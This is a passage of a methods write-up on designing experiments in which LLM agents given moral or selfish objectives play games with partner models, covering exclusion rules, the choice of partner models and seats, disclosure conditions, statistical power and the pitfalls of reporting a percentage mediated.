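The experimenter should use these checks to choose models and wordings in a pilot, then keep every game in the main experiment. Dropping games in which the agent failed a check would undo the randomisation, because the remaining moral and selfish games might differ in other ways. Dropping games with answers that the program can't read would cause the same problem. The cheap-talk researchers excluded 39 of their 19,200 games for this reason, then repeated the analysis with them included and found the same pattern of significant results.

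It also helps to report how often the new objective changed the treated agent's moves, because a partner can't react to moral conduct that never occurred. Mahale makes the general point that a zero effect is uninformative if the intervention never changed anything.

### Choosing partners, seats and what to disclose

The results of an experiment with one partner model mostly reflect how that model behaves. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) tested models in a game where players take turns deciding whether to end it by taking a resource. Default behaviour differed more between models than between versions of the game or prompt. GPT-5.4 took the resource every time from the third decision on, although GPT-5.1, released less than six months earlier, had cooperated. A result can therefore become outdated when a provider replaces the partner model.

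Experimenters should report results for each partner model separately. Jung and colleagues found that one partner model cooperated more in response to a moral agent and another cooperated less. The average change in such a case could be close to zero even though both partners changed their behavior.

When the players have different roles, the experimenter must also decide whose objective to change. In the hidden-role game of *Even More Deception*, the seer can check other players' identities. Benevolent seers revealed their role or what they had learned in 53% of their statements, and individualistic seers in 37%. Ordinary villagers, who could only reveal their role, did so in 13% of their statements when benevolent and 11% when individualistic. Changing the seer's objective would give partners much more to react to than changing a villager's.

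Each experiment should include games where the partner is told nothing about the treated agent's objective. Comparing these with games where the partner is told the true objective shows how much disclosure adds.

### How many games are needed

Suppose group welfare has a standard deviation of 1.5 points within each cell. This is close to the largest value in the one-round example, where the standard deviations of the four cells range from 0.98 to 1.57. With 200 games per cell, each cell's average has a standard error of 1.5/√200 = 0.106. The difference between two cells has a standard error of √2 × 0.106 = 0.15, and the interaction, which uses all four cells, has a standard error of 2 × 0.106 = 0.21.

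| | Value in the example | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effect | 2.00 | 0.15 | 1.71 to 2.29 |
| Direct effect, treated agent first | 1.44 | 0.15 | 1.15 to 1.73 |
| Mediated effect, partner first | 1.04 | 0.15 | 0.75 to 1.33 |
| Interaction | −0.48 | 0.21 | −0.90 to −0.06 |

Eight hundred games are plenty for the first three quantities, but an interaction of this size would reach statistical significance in only about 62% of such experiments. Raising that to 80% would take about 310 games per cell. Estimating the interaction as precisely as the other effects would take 400 per cell, or 8,000 one-round games in total with five partner models.

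These calculations treat each game as one observation because rounds within a game depend on each other. Two hundred ten-round games contain 2,000 rounds, but if any two rounds of the same game have a correlation of 0.5, those rounds carry about as much information as 364 independent ones. Treating them all as independent would make the standard error less than half its true size. Ye and colleagues treat each run as one observation. With 30 runs per condition, even their 75-point drop in cooperation has a 95% interval from 62 to 88 points. In the cheap-talk study, the researchers calculate intervals by repeatedly resampling whole games.

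With live substitution, the unit of analysis is the whole run, which consists of one partner game and the agents that receive its moves. Because a selfish and a moral agent receive the same moves, the experimenter can compare them within each run. If their results correlate at 0.5, this comparison reduces the standard error of the direct effect from 0.15 to 0.11. If agents carry notes from one game to the next, the unit has to be the whole series of games.

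### Why a percentage can fail

Researchers often report the percentage mediated, which is the mediated effect divided by the total effect. It works reasonably well when the direct and mediated effects have the same sign and the total is large. In the one-round example, the mediated effect is 0.56 of the total 2.00 points, or 28%, when the treated agent changes first. With 200 games per cell, the 95% interval runs from about 15% to 41%.

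The percentage becomes meaningless when the total effect is close to zero. Suppose the direct effect is 1.5 points and partners' reactions cancel nearly all of it, leaving a total of 0.1. The mediated effect is then −1.4 points, or −1,400% of the total. If the direct effect stays the same but chance moves the measured total to 0.2, the percentage becomes −650%, and if the total is −0.1, it becomes +1,600%. With a standard error of 0.15, the same agents could produce any of these percentages, although the mediated effect is clearly negative in all three cases and varies by no more than 0.3 points.

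Comparisons between partners are also distorted when the direct and mediated effects have opposite signs. Suppose one partner reduces a direct effect of 1 point by 0.8, while another adds 2 points to a direct effect of zero. The mediated share of the total effect, ignoring signs, is 400% for the first partner and 100% for the second, even though the second partner's reaction is 2.5 times as large. Mahale describes the same error in a ranking that the draft's preregistered plan had used.
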